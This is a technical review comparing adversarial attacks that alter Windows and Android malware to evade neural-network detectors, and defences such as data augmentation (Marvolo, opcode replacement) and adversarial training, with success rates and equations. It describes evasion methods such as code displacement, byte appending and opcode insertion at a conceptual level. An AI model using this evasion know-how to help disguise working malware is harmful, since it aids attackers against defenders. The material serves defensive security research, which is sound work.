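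The researchers also checked behaviour more thoroughly than the other studies did. They ran a random tenth of the successful files in a sandbox and compared the system functions each file called with those its original called. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so they first ran the originals twice to measure the normal variation. By this test, 91.7% to 93.5% of the MalGuise files kept their behaviour, compared with 39% to 51% for the *Malware Makeover* attack.

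That result conflicts with the test by Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, in which all ten altered files still worked. If half of their altered files had been broken, the probability of all ten working would have been about 0.1%. The software fault that Lucas, Pai and colleagues later fixed may explain some of the failures. The two studies also used different files, and the MalGuise team had an interest in a rival attack performing poorly.

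### Android opcodes and recorded system calls

The closest test of an opcode-sequence detector is on Android. In *Can you See me?*, Soi, Maiorca and colleagues (2023) attacked a convolutional network, designed by McLaughlin and others, that reads an app's opcodes in order. They altered about 1,000 malicious apps in three ways. The first inserted the explicit "do nothing" instruction without using the detector. The other two shifted each method's opcodes to make room and filled part of the space with opcodes chosen to lower the detector's score. One inserted these opcodes directly, and the other placed them behind a condition that is never met. The attacker had gray-box access, meaning knowledge of how the detector prepared its input.

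| Apps | Detection rate | Attack success rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | |
| Plain insertion | 45% | 52% |
| Shifted insertion, chosen opcodes | 24% | 74% |
| Shifted insertion behind a condition | 38% | 59% |

Unguided insertion thus caused most of the loss, probably for two reasons. Soi and colleagues believe that the "do nothing" instruction does not occur naturally in Android apps. If so, the network's training data probably did not include it. The network also processes only the first 8,192 opcodes, so insertions may push some of the original code past that limit. The figure for unguided insertion is less certain than the others, because the paper's text repeats the results for unaltered apps while its summary table gives 45%.

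The team mainly wanted to know how visible each change would be to an analyst. On their scale, where 1 is the most conspicuous, plain insertion scored 1, and they note that software could recognise and possibly remove it automatically. The two guided versions scored 0.53 and 0.46, with the less effective one slightly better hidden. Soi and colleagues rebuilt the altered apps and ran about 30% of them in an emulator for one minute each, which would reveal crashes but could miss later malicious actions.

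Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, also attacked networks that read sequences, but of system calls or calls to Android's programming interface, recorded while programs ran, rather than opcodes. Inserting harmless calls succeeded against four kinds of network an average of 67.5% of the time on one dataset and 59.3% on the other. A method that inserted calls at random positions averaged 16.7% on the Linux dataset. The attacker needed the malware's source code but no access to the detector's internals, and trained a substitute model from the detector's responses. The team rebuilt 80 public exploit programs with the added calls, and all 80 evaded the networks. They do not report testing whether the exploits still worked.

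This attack suggests that recording behaviour does not by itself remove the weakness. It gives little indication of how much detection an opcode detector would lose, because a program makes far fewer system calls than it has instructions, and each call has a visible effect on the system.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The figures below are for the guided changes. Those for *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* and for Soi and colleagues are calculated from the fall in detection.

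| Study | Detector and access | Malicious files | Size of the change | Attack success rate | Check on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | MalConv, white-box | 100 | up to 5% of file size | 97% of attempts | ten malicious files in a sandbox, plus benign programs |
| *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* | MalConv, white-box | 2,765 | up to 5% of file size | about 52% | none reported |
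| Zhang and colleagues | two graph networks, score visible | about 775 | about 0.2% more instructions | 100% | none, graphs only |
| *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* | MalConv, score visible | 10,000 | no-effect code up to 5% of original size | 34% or 97%, by threshold | a tenth of successful files in a sandbox |
| Soi and colleagues | Android opcode network, gray-box | about 1,000 | about four instructions per method | 59–74% | about 30% of apps in an emulator |
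| Tan and colleagues | four call-sequence networks, black-box | not stated | 18–21% more calls | 59–68% on average | 80 programs rebuilt |

An attack's measured success can depend heavily on the detector's false-alarm limit. MalGuise's success rate against MalConv was 34.4% at a limit of 1% and 97.4% at 0.1%. The stricter limit requires a higher score threshold, so a malicious file's score has to fall less before the file passes. Before the attack, MalConv detected 99.2% of the malware at the 1% limit and 86.5% at 0.1%. After it, MalConv still caught about 65% and 2%, respectively. The graph networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked flagged about 5% of benign programs. At a 0.1% limit, the attacks would probably have had higher success rates, but the networks would also have caught less malware before the attacks.

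Lucas, Sharif and colleagues used only files that the detectors had caught with high confidence, which makes evasion harder, and only small, unpacked files, which are easier to alter. The MalGuise team ran the same attack on all 10,000 of their test files and measured a 39.7% success rate against MalConv at the 0.1% threshold. They suggest that the attack ignores the features each detector relies on, but this is a weak explanation for MalConv because the attack follows that network's own gradients. Including unsuitable files probably matters more. In the later work by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, about 62% of malicious files met the selection rules. A similar share in the MalGuise test would limit success to about 62%, which would explain only part of the gap between the two results. The rest may come from differences in the two MalConv models' training data.

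"Small" also has several meanings. Five percent of a one-megabyte file is about 50,000 bytes, enough for many instructions. The Android edits added only a few instructions each, but the average method had 12 lines, so the edits made methods about a third longer. MalGuise changed no more than four basic blocks in over 98% of the files that evaded a detector, but one changed block can contain many inserted instructions.

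Small changes made to evade a detector can sometimes be detected themselves. In the 2024 reuse of the *Malware Makeover* attack, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell displaced files from originals. It caught 99.8% of the files altered against MalConv and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the originals. It did much worse on in-place rewriting, catching 71% and wrongly flagging 30%. The MalGuise team wrote rules to detect their own changes, and the broader rule caught 96.9% of the altered files but also flagged 52.2% of benign ones. Simplifying the code before classification reduced MalGuise's success from 97.5% to 80.3% against MalGraph, from 99.3% to 93.9% against Magic, and from 97.8% to 74.6% against MalConv.

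### Success rates as a lower bound

If the altered files still work, an attack's success rate is a lower bound on how often a detector can be evaded in the worst case. The true rate may be higher, because a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. The graph networks looked robust against the *Malware Makeover* attack, but other changes evaded them almost every time. MalGuise's success rate against MalConv at the 1% threshold rose from 34.4% to 97.8% when the researchers used only the kinds of inserted instruction that had worked most often.

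Requiring the altered files to keep working can shrink the bound considerably. In the MalGuise team's tests, the *Malware Makeover* attack evaded MalConv 39.7% of the time at the 0.1% threshold. Of the sampled successes, 50.8% kept their behaviour, so only about 20% of the files that MalConv had caught both evaded it and still worked. The same calculation for MalGuise gives about 89%.

These rates don't measure how often real attackers use guided changes, because the researchers altered the test files themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that many malware writers anonymously submit unfinished programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, and that some revise them until no product raises an alarm. The verdicts give these writers roughly the access that MalGuise had in its verdict-only tests, but revising a program by hand after a few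 scans is much less systematic than an automated search against one model. To estimate how common such searches are, researchers would have to look for traces of guided changes in malware collected from victims.

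## Augmentation tested on ordinary malware

*ADAPT* (2025), a paper on keeping detectors up to date as malware changes, points out that developers of image classifiers routinely train on altered copies of their images, but few malware researchers do the same. Rotating a photograph does not change what it shows, whereas randomly changed program features may describe a program that no longer works or no longer does harm. Two studies from 2021 and 2022 nevertheless found that augmentation helps on ordinary malware, meaning files that nobody had altered to fool the detector under test.

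### Six ways to alter an opcode sequence

McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon released their study in June 2021 and revised it in March 2022. They believed it was the first systematic comparison of augmentation methods for Android detectors that read opcode sequences. Their small convolutional network, which examines eight opcodes at a time, trained on sequences altered in one of six ways:

- Blanking replaces randomly chosen opcodes with a special symbol that occurs in no real program. The symbol stands for missing information, unlike the "do nothing" instruction, which is a real opcode.
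- Random replacement exchanges randomly chosen opcodes for others drawn at random from the instruction set.
- Similar-instruction replacement draws the new opcode from a hand-made list based on instruction names, so one kind of move may replace another.
- Correlated blanking picks a few opcodes from the instruction set and blanks every occurrence of them, so the network cannot depend on any single instruction.
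- Language-model replacement uses a small model that has learned which opcodes occur in similar contexts. It exchanges an opcode for one of its ten nearest neighbours.
- Self-embedding replacement also picks from the ten nearest neighbours, but it measures nearness with the embeddings that the detector itself has learned.

McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon devised the self-embedding method. They suspected that a language model trained to predict missing opcodes would learn different similarities between opcodes than a network trained to detect malware. The method copies the detector's embeddings at the start of each pass through the data. These embeddings are random when training begins, so early replacements are also random, and later ones become more plausible as the network learns.

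Two settings control how much the training sequences are altered. The strength is the share of a program's opcodes that the method changes or, for correlated blanking, the share of the instruction set that it blanks. McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon tried six strengths between 0.05 and 0.5. The other setting is the probability that a program is altered on a given pass through the training data. They fixed it at 0.5 because varying both settings would have taken too much computation, so about half of the training examples were altered. A new alteration was made each time, so the network rarely trained on the same altered copy twice.

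### Gains on unaltered apps

The smaller of their two datasets held 2,123 apps, of which 1,260 were malware from 49 families. The larger had roughly 10,000 malicious apps from the security company McAfee and 10,000 clean ones from Google Play. The researchers removed duplicates and divided each dataset into five parts. They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test set.

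Their measure was the F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of malicious apps detected, FP the number of benign apps flagged, and FN the number of malicious apps missed. A perfect detector scores 1. The table lists each method's best average score, the strength that produced it, and the method's score at a strength of 0.4.

| Method | Small dataset, best (strength) | Small, at 0.4 | Large dataset, best (strength) | Large, at 0.4 |
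|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.949 | | 0.944 | |
| Blanking | 0.955 (0.2) | 0.947 | 0.949 (0.2) | 0.947 |
| Random replacement | 0.957 (0.05) | 0.942 | 0.948 (0.05) | 0.940 |
| Similar instructions | 0.955 (0.05) | 0.948 | 0.947 (0.05 and 0.1) | 0.944 |
| Correlated blanking | 0.954 (0.2) | 0.951 | 0.949 (0.2) | 0.944 |
| Language model | 0.958 (0.05) | 0.935 | 0.949 (0.05) | 0.941 |
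| Self-embedding | 0.959 (0.2) | 0.950 | 0.951 (0.2) | 0.948 |

Every method helped at some strength, and self-embedding helped most on both datasets. Self-embedding and the two blanking methods worked best at a strength of 0.2, and the other three worked best at 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.4, four of the six methods did worse than no augmentation on each dataset, though on the larger dataset two of those four were only slightly worse. At 0.5, only self-embedding helped.

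The network's design may explain the decline at high strengths. Altering a fifth of the opcodes at random leaves a run of eight untouched about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and altering two fifths leaves it untouched less than 2% of the time. Because of max-pooling, each filter needs only one good match. If a telltale run occurs ten times in a program, at least one copy stays intact about 84% of the time at a strength of 0.2, but only about 16% of the time at 0.4. At 0.4, many altered training examples would therefore be labeled "malicious" without containing the pattern that justified the label. Self-embedding may tolerate higher strengths because it swaps opcodes that the network already treats as similar, which changes a filter's response less.

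Augmentation also substituted for a larger network. On the larger dataset, the usual 64-filter network trained with self-embedding slightly outperformed a 128-filter network trained without augmentation, and it was faster to train and run. The best combination of augmentation methods, self-embedding with blanking, did slightly worse than self-embedding alone.

### From a 0.01 gain to an 18% cut in error

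McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon summarise the benefit of self-embedding as an error rate 18% lower on the small dataset and 12% lower on the large one. These figures treat 1 − F1 as the error:

| Dataset | Error before | Error after | Fall | Fall as a share of the error before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05061 | 0.04119 | 0.00942 | 18.6% |
| Large | 0.05637 | 0.04939 | 0.00698 | 12.4% |

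The percentages are correct, but the gains are smaller than they sound because the starting error was small. If misses and false alarms were about equally common, mistakes would fall from roughly 128 to 104 among 2,123 apps on the small dataset, and from about 1,130 to 990 among 20,000 apps on the large one.

Some of the gain may be due to chance. McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon compared 36 combinations of method and strength on each dataset and reported the best, using the same five folds to choose the strength and to measure the result. Without a separate validation set, the highest score tends to be inflated by chance. The scores on the small dataset look noisy. Random replacement scored 0.957 at a strength of 0.05, 0.950 at 0.1 and 0.954 at 0.2, and these differences are comparable in size to the gains. The published scores are averages, with no measure of variation between folds.

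This objection is weaker for self-embedding than for the other methods. Self-embedding beat the unaugmented network at all six strengths on both datasets. Averaging over all six, which avoids selecting the best one, gives a gain of about 0.004 on the small dataset and 0.005 on the large one, cutting error by 8% to 9%. The best strength was also the same on both datasets, so a developer who had tuned it on one would have obtained the full reported gain on the other. Some improvement on new data is therefore likely, though it may be less than 18% or 12%.

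The test apps probably also resembled the training apps. The small dataset had about 26 malicious apps per family on average, so most families would have appeared in both training and test unless McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon kept families together when they split the data, which they do not mention. In that case, the scores mainly reflect how well the network recognises new members of families it has already seen. Malware also made up about half of each dataset. It is much rarer on a phone or in an app store, where the same network would have a lower F1 because a larger share of its alarms would be false. The study does not report a detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm limit.

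The altered sequences did not have to come from working programs, so the network learned to ignore changes that no attacker could make to a working app, such as blanking every move instruction. All six methods preserve sequence length, whereas Soi and colleagues inserted opcodes when they attacked a network that McLaughlin had helped design. McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon did not simulate an attacker, so their results do not show whether augmentation would reduce the detection lost to such insertions.

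### Marvolo: altering the programs themselves

An alternative is to alter complete programs without changing their behaviour. *Marvolo* (Wong, Raff and colleagues, 2022) describes software that does this for Windows files. It is intended for organisations that cannot afford large collections of malware, for which access to the original files can cost up to $400,000 a year. The researchers' MalConv model was 91% accurate after training on 600,000 files from Ember, a large commercial collection, but only 60–71% accurate after training on small public datasets.

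Wong and colleagues first examined the malware in Ember to see how families vary. Malware authors often release new versions of old programs, altering the code but not the behaviour, because this takes much less work than writing new malware. In five representative families, the median difference between two files ranged from 38% to 99% of their bytes. Wong and colleagues found no traces of such alterations in the benign files they analysed.

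Marvolo imitates this process. It disassembles a program into basic blocks, applies a random mixture of behaviour-preserving changes to some of them and reassembles the file. Some changes, such as inserting code with no effect or substituting equivalent instructions, are common in malware. Others imitate compiler optimisations and produce plausible new versions of benign files. After each change, Marvolo checks that the altered block would still read the same values from registers and memory, and undoes the change if it would not. The new file inherits the original's label, so no analyst has to examine it.

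Processing a small dataset this way could take thousands of hours. Many files in a malware family contain identical code and differ only in their data, so Marvolo alters the code once and copies the result into the other files. It also saves several versions from each run, and together these two methods made it 79 times faster.

Wong and colleagues trained MalConv on 10,000 to 30,000 files, continued training with altered files added, and tested it on 200,000 Ember files. Accuracy started at 61.3% and rose by one to five percentage points, with gains of about 3.5 points from 3,000 altered files and 5 points from 6,000. The gains were similar on malware families absent from training. On a Brazilian collection of 50,000 files, which was already more varied, the median gain was 2 points.

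Wong and colleagues used a more memory-efficient successor to MalConv in the version they published at a 2023 conference. They also reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%. Marvolo raised the AUC by 5 to 10 points from 65.2%, which matters to analysts who use the scores to decide which files to examine first.

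Wong and colleagues also compared Marvolo with four kinds of opcode augmentation, each supplying 6,000 altered files. Inserting, dropping or replacing opcodes improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points and changed the AUC by between −3.9 and +0.7 points, while Marvolo improved them by 4.1 and 9.1 points. This suggests that Marvolo's benefit did not come simply from extra training, but the comparison is a weak test of the opcode methods. Wong and colleagues converted the altered opcode sequences into files for a network that reads raw bytes, while McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon had designed their methods for a network that reads opcodes. The comparison also left out self-embedding, McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon's best method.

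The largest gain, from 61.3% to about 66% accuracy, closed only about a sixth of the gap to the 91% that MalConv reached with the full training set. Detectors that compare files by how they compress gained only about one point of accuracy, apparently because compression hides some of the changes. Adding more altered files soon led to overfitting, in which the network learns peculiarities of the altered copies, so Wong and colleagues recommend starting with a small number.

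The evidence on which changes help most is inconsistent. In the 2022 version, renaming registers and inserting conditions with a fixed outcome each improved accuracy by about 5 points when applied to malware. In the 2023 version, the gains from those two changes were 1.8 and 1.0 points, and substituting equivalent instructions helped most, at 3.2 points. The network changed between the two versions, but such a large difference in results suggests that the ranking is unreliable.

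Some of the altered files did not run because of bugs in the rewriting software. Wong and colleagues argue that this does not matter for a detector that never runs the files, and the accuracy gains support this argument. But the failures weaken the claim that Marvolo's files are realistic copies of what malware authors produce, since Marvolo's check that behaviour was preserved did not catch them.

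A more serious uncertainty is what the network learned. Wong and colleagues attribute the gains on new families to patterns left by the code changes, which the network can recognise in unrelated malware. If so, the network may partly have learned that obfuscated code is malicious. That rule is useful on Ember, but legitimate developers also obfuscate programs to protect them from copying, and the study does not report how many benign files the detector flagged before and after augmentation. The omission matters because in *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026), adding synthetic examples to a detector's internal representation raised detection of new variants from 89% to 98% but also increased false alarms.

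### Generalisation and robustness

Both studies measured generalisation, which is how well a detector performs on new files from much the same source as its training data. Robustness to an attacker is a different property. Let P(x) be the set of all versions of a file x that an attacker could produce without changing its behaviour, and let y be its correct label. For a detector f, the two kinds of error are

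ordinary error = average over files of [f(x) ≠ y]

robust error = average over files of [f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in P(x)]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The set P(x) includes x itself, so the robust error is at least as large as the ordinary error. Nothing limits how much larger it can be. A detector could classify every file correctly as it stands and still fail on one altered version of each, which would give an ordinary error of 0% and a robust error of 100%.

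Augmentation reduces a third quantity, the average error over randomly altered copies, which can be very small even when the robust error is high. The sequences that McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon used may not belong to P(x), because many of them do not correspond to a working program.

A detector can have a low ordinary error and a high robust error because it relies on features that are informative in ordinary files but easy to change. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on neural networks, reports that such features are enough for good accuracy on ordinary data but leave the classifier vulnerable to small changes. For example, Zhang and colleagues' graph networks apparently relied on rare opcodes, which help on ordinary files but are easy for an attacker to insert. Augmentation discourages reliance on a feature only if the altered copies change that feature.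 Otherwise, training on more files may reinforce the reliance, because the feature still predicts the label.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the relationship between robustness and generalisation in image classifiers. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images of letters, digits or clothing, then attacked each one with small changes to the pixels of 1,000 test images. More training data steadily reduced the error on unmodified images, but the attacks succeeded about as often as before, except against adversarially trained networks. Better generalisation did not make the networks less robust either.

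However, when Stutz and colleagues allowed only changes that produced another plausible image, such as a slightly rotated letter, attacks succeeded less often as the network's error on ordinary images fell. This was because the altered images resembled ones the network might encounter anyway. By analogy, augmentation should help more against the generic obfuscation that malware authors commonly use than against changes optimised for one detector, which may produce programs unlike ordinary ones. The analogy is loose because an attacker can slightly adjust any pixel but can make only certain edits to a program.

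Generic obfuscation can hurt a detector that otherwise generalises well. *Evaluating Opcodes for Detection of Obfuscated Android Malware* (2022) describes an opcode-sequence detector that worked well on ordinary apps but significantly worse on obfuscated ones.

A higher detection rate on ordinary malware raises detection of attacked files only in proportion. If augmentation raises ordinary detection from 95% to 96% and an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both versions, detection under attack rises from 9.5% to 9.6%. A substantial improvement would require a lower attack success rate, which researchers can measure only by attacking the augmented detector. Lucas and colleagues did this with a MalConv model that was 98.5% accurate on ordinary test files. Guided displacement evaded the original model 90% of the time and still evaded the model trained on randomly displaced copies 78% of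 the time.

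## Random augmentation and adversarial training compared

The 90% and 78% figures come from a 2023 experiment in which Lucas and colleagues retrained one detector on random changes and on guided changes, then attacked every version in the same way. Earlier adversarial training for malware detectors had mostly used lists of features. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), for example, uses a string of yes-or-no entries as input, so a misleading example can be made by switching some of them. A misleading program file takes far longer to make because it must still run. Even after Lucas and colleagues had sped up the software, one file took between 30 seconds and a few hours.

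### The experiment

The data were the 278,316 Windows files from the *Malware Makeover* study, about half of them malicious. Four fifths were used for training, and the rest were split equally between validation and testing. Every retraining run started from the MalConv network trained in that study, so any difference in attack success came from the retraining, not from new data or a new design.

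Each training batch held four original files and four altered copies. One pass through the training data took 55,000 batches, or 220,000 altered copies, and the team saved the network after 10,000, 25,000 and 55,000 batches. The copies came from 101,164 training files that the software could alter. These included benign files, which should discourage the network from learning that altered code is malicious. Lucas and colleagues argue that if the copies had come from only a few programs, the network could have memorised the bytes that no edit can change and recognised every copy by them.

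The team tested each saved network on the same 100 malicious files as the earlier study, none of which had been in the training data. They attacked it with in-place rewriting, and with displacement and byte appending at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%. They ran each of these seven attacks five times per file, with up to 200 rounds per run, for a total of 3,500 attempts per network. The attacks had white-box access to the retrained network, so they were guided by the hardened detector rather than the original.

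An attempt succeeded if the file's score ended below the network's 0.1% false-alarm threshold. Lucas and colleagues recalculated this threshold for every network before attacking it. A network that gave all files higher scores would therefore have been no harder to evade, because its threshold would have risen too.

### What adversarial training minimises

Lucas and colleagues write the training goal as a weighted sum:

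minimise over θ: Σ [ λ · max L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x, θ), y) ]

The sum runs over all training files, and the maximum runs over all x′ in P(x). The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the set of numbers that the network learns.
- x is a training file and y its correct label, malicious or benign.
- f(x, θ) is the network's output for the file.
- L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the correct label.
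- P(x) is the set of versions of x that behave identically, as in the definition of robust error.
- λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that divides the effort between altered and original files.

The first term is the worst-case loss, meaning the loss on the version of the file that misleads the current network most. The second term is the ordinary training loss. Lucas and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which corresponds to the four originals and four copies in each batch. The equal split comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who used it to train image classifiers and kept 0.5 because their first guess worked well enough.

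Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, because P(x) contains too many programs. Lucas and colleagues approximated it with a guided attack of one to ten rounds for code changes, and trained on the resulting file whether or not it fooled the network. Random augmentation replaces the maximum with an average over randomly chosen members of P(x). The two kinds of training can therefore use the same classes of edit and the same labels, and differ only in how they choose the edits.

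### Random and guided changes side by side

The cleanest comparison is for displacement, where the random-training and guided-training networks both trained for a full pass on copies with up to five rounds of displacement at all three budgets. Guided displacement attacks succeeded 90% of the time against the original network, 78% after random training and 13% after guided training.

For byte appending, the random copies had arbitrary bytes added at the end, up to 1% of file size, and the guided copies had the same amount of chosen bytes added. Attack success fell from 84% to 79% after training on the random copies and to 30% after training on the guided copies.

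In-place rewriting succeeded only 26% of the time against the original network, and random training left that figure unchanged. Guided training reduced it to 18% with one round per copy and to 7% with ten. This comparison is less even than the other two because the random training stopped after 25,000 batches and used up to five rounds, but one round of guided rewriting still helped more than the random training did.

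The table gives average attack success across the budgets. The figures for guided displacement and guided in-place rewriting are also averaged over four networks trained with one, three, five or ten rounds. All results except those for random in-place rewriting are for a full pass of training. Dashes mark results that Lucas and colleagues do not report.

| Copies used in training | Displacement succeeds | In-place rewriting succeeds | Byte appending succeeds | Ordinary detection at 0.1% false alarms |
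|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Random displacement | 78% | 28% | 80% | about 95% |
| Random in-place rewriting | – | 26% | – | – |
| Random appending | – | – | 79% | – |
| Guided displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Guided in-place rewriting | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95.4% |
| Guided appending, 1% budget | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three guided | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

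In the abstract, Lucas and colleagues write that data augmentation "does not deter" state-of-the-art attacks. This is too strong for the displacement result, since random training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that had worked before. With only 100 test files, the fall in attack success from 90% to 78% is borderline evidence of a real effect, but every network was tested on the same files, which makes a real effect more likely. The five-point gain against byte appending is much less certain.

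The abstract is about right as practical advice. If an attacker could displace code in every malicious file, the original network would detect roughly 10% of them, the network trained on random copies 21%, and the network trained on guided displacement 82%. Making the copies at random also saves little or no time. Guided displacement and appending took only 12% to 20% longer than the random versions, and guided in-place rewriting was almost four times faster, at 132 seconds per file instead of 478, though the team had optimised the guided software.

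### Why random changes teach so little

With the usual loss, the correction a network makes after seeing a training example is proportional to the gap between its output and the label. If a malicious file, labeled 1, scores 0.99, the gap is 0.01, and training on it changes almost nothing. If an altered copy scores 0.01, the gap is 0.99, and the correction is 99 times as large.

Detectors already recognize most randomly altered malware, so training on it teaches them little. In the *Malware Makeover* tests, random variants almost never evaded the detectors. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), a cruder change, randomly corrupting 10% of a file's bytes, lowered an ordinary MalConv's accuracy only from 98.70% to 97.18%.

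Finding useful training examples by trial and error is also slow for image classifiers. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) describes a collection of handwritten digits enlarged with small random distortions, and only about 2.2% of the distorted digits misled a classifier.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why random changes are much weaker than changes chosen by an attacker. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, each weight has a size of about m, and an attacker can move every input by a small amount ε. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score shifts by about ε·m·n. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they typically shift it by only about ε·m·√n. With 10,000 inputs, the attacker's shift is about 100 times larger.

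In their experiment on digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the images they altered to mislead it. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. The calculation applies only loosely to malware, because MalConv is not a weighted sum and a program's bytes cannot all change freely. Still, the results on programs follow the same pattern.

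Random displacement may have helped a little because it exposes the network to moved code and filler, which guided displacement also produces. Random in-place rewriting lacks this advantage because it leaves most of the file unchanged.

Guided training is not always enough either. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) studies models that read source code. Guided training that ignored the rules of the programming language typically improved their robustness by less than half a percentage point. The researchers suspect that this training damaged keywords whose exact form matters. Lucas and colleagues' in-place and displaced copies avoid this problem because they are meant to be working programs.

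### How strong the training attack must be

The test attacks ran for up to 200 rounds, but the training attacks did not need to. Most of the protection against displacement came from the first round, and each additional round added less:

| Rounds of displacement per training copy | Average time per copy | Displacement success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 seconds | 30% |
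| 3 | 45 seconds | 16% |
| 5 | 63 seconds | 13% |
| 10 | 101 seconds | 9% |

Early in training, the attack that produced the training copies often succeeded within a few rounds. As the network became harder to fool, the attack almost always used all the rounds it was allowed.

Training on small changes also protected against larger ones. A network trained only on displacement with a 1% budget resisted attacks with a 5% budget almost as well as one trained on all three budgets. This is encouraging because an attacker could otherwise defeat the defence by adding more bytes.

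With byte appending, larger training budgets greatly reduced detection. The network trained on appended copies at 1%, 3% and 5% detected only 17% of ordinary malware at the 0.1% false-alarm threshold, and all three attacks succeeded against it about 94% of the time. The attacks probably didn't cause most of those successes, since a network that misses 83% of malware will let most malicious files through unaltered. For this reason, Lucas and colleagues used only the 1% version in their other comparisons.

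The lowest success rate for displacement was 5%, against a network given a full pass of training on ten-round copies at all budgets. For in-place rewriting, the lowest was 6%. The team selected these networks using the same 100 files it used to report the results, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The averages in the first table do not depend on this selection.

### The cost in ordinary detection

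Adversarial training made the detector worse on unaltered files, particularly at first. The table shows detection rates, using the 0.1% false-alarm threshold, at the three points where the team saved the networks. The original network's rate was 96.1%.

| Training copies | After 10,000 batches | After 25,000 | After 55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided displacement | 89.8% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Guided in-place rewriting | 92.4% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
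| Guided appending, 1% budget | 84.4% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| All three | 83.8% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

The detector became robust faster than it recovered its detection of ordinary malware. The success rate of displacement attacks fell to 21% after 10,000 batches, and the remaining 45,000 batches reduced it only to 14%. Stopping at 10,000 batches would have saved most of the computation, but the detector would have missed about one in ten ordinary malicious files instead of one in twenty. Lucas and colleagues stopped after one full pass through the training data because of the time it took. Detection was still rising, so longer training might recover more of the lost detection.

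They suspect that displacement disturbed the network more than in-place rewriting did because displaced copies fooled it more often. Each copy that fools the network produces a large correction, and many large corrections can make the network worse at classifying ordinary files.

Of the 13,906 malicious test files, the original network missed about 545 and the network trained on all three attacks missed about 1,220. Whether the extra misses are acceptable depends on how much malware has undergone guided changes. If displacement were the only attack and worked on every type of file, the network trained on all three attacks would catch more malware overall than the original only if more than about 7% of malicious files were displaced to evade the detector. For the networks trained on displacement alone, the break-even share is about 2%. Researchers do not know the real share.

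The alternatives Lucas and colleagues considered also had drawbacks. They tested a defence from the earlier study that hides a random quarter of each file's executable bytes from MalConv. Ordinary detection fell from 96% to 56%, and displacement still succeeded 65% of the time. Converting every program to a standard form before scanning defends well against in-place rewriting, but the defender must disassemble and rewrite each file at every scan, whereas adversarial training does its extra work before the detector goes into use.

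### Protection against attacks absent from training

An attacker can use a method that the defender did not train on, and training against one method protected unevenly against others. Training on displacement reduced the success rate of in-place rewriting from 26% to 15%, the same level that training on in-place rewriting reached after 10,000 batches. It also reduced that of byte appending from 84% to 65%. Training on in-place rewriting gave little protection against the other two methods. Displacement still succeeded 81% of the time and byte appending 83%.

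According to Lucas and colleagues, training on displacement copies also helps defend against appending because both attacks insert unbroken stretches of bytes chosen for their effect on the detector. The results for different numbers of rounds fit this explanation. Training on copies made with one round, in which the attack mainly moves the code, reduced appending success by only five points. Training on copies made with ten rounds, which gave the attack more time to choose the inserted bytes, reduced it by 29 points.

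The averages hide how much an attacker could gain by choosing the right method. In a 2024 follow-up, Lucas, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, list the most robust network from each type of training and its results against all seven attacks. They judge each network by the most successful attack against it:

| Training | Most successful attack | Its success rate | Ordinary detection |
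|---|---|---|---|
| None | Displacement, 5% budget | 99% | 96% |
| Guided in-place rewriting | Byte appending, 5% budget | 94% | 96% |
| Guided displacement | Byte appending, 5% budget | 71% | 93% |
| Guided appending | Displacement, 5% budget | 80% | 87% |
| All three | Byte appending, 5% budget | 33% | 91% |

By this measure, training on in-place rewriting alone provides almost no benefit, although it reduces that attack's success rate to 7%. Training on all three attacks works much better than training on any one of them. It is weakest against byte appending, which a defender can also counter by blanking out the parts of a file that hold no instructions, unless the attacker disguises those parts.

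Combined training protected slightly less well than specialised training against displacement and in-place rewriting. Displacement succeeded in 14% of attempts against the combined network and 9% against the networks trained on ten-round displacement. In-place rewriting succeeded in 13% against the combined network and 7% against the specialist. The combined network was trained on only a third as many copies of each kind, which may explain the difference. Byte appending succeeded less often against the combined network than against the specialist (21% versus 30%), probably because training on displaced copies also gives some resistance to inserted bytes. Lucas and colleagues suggest that several specialised networks working together might do better still, but they did not build such a system.

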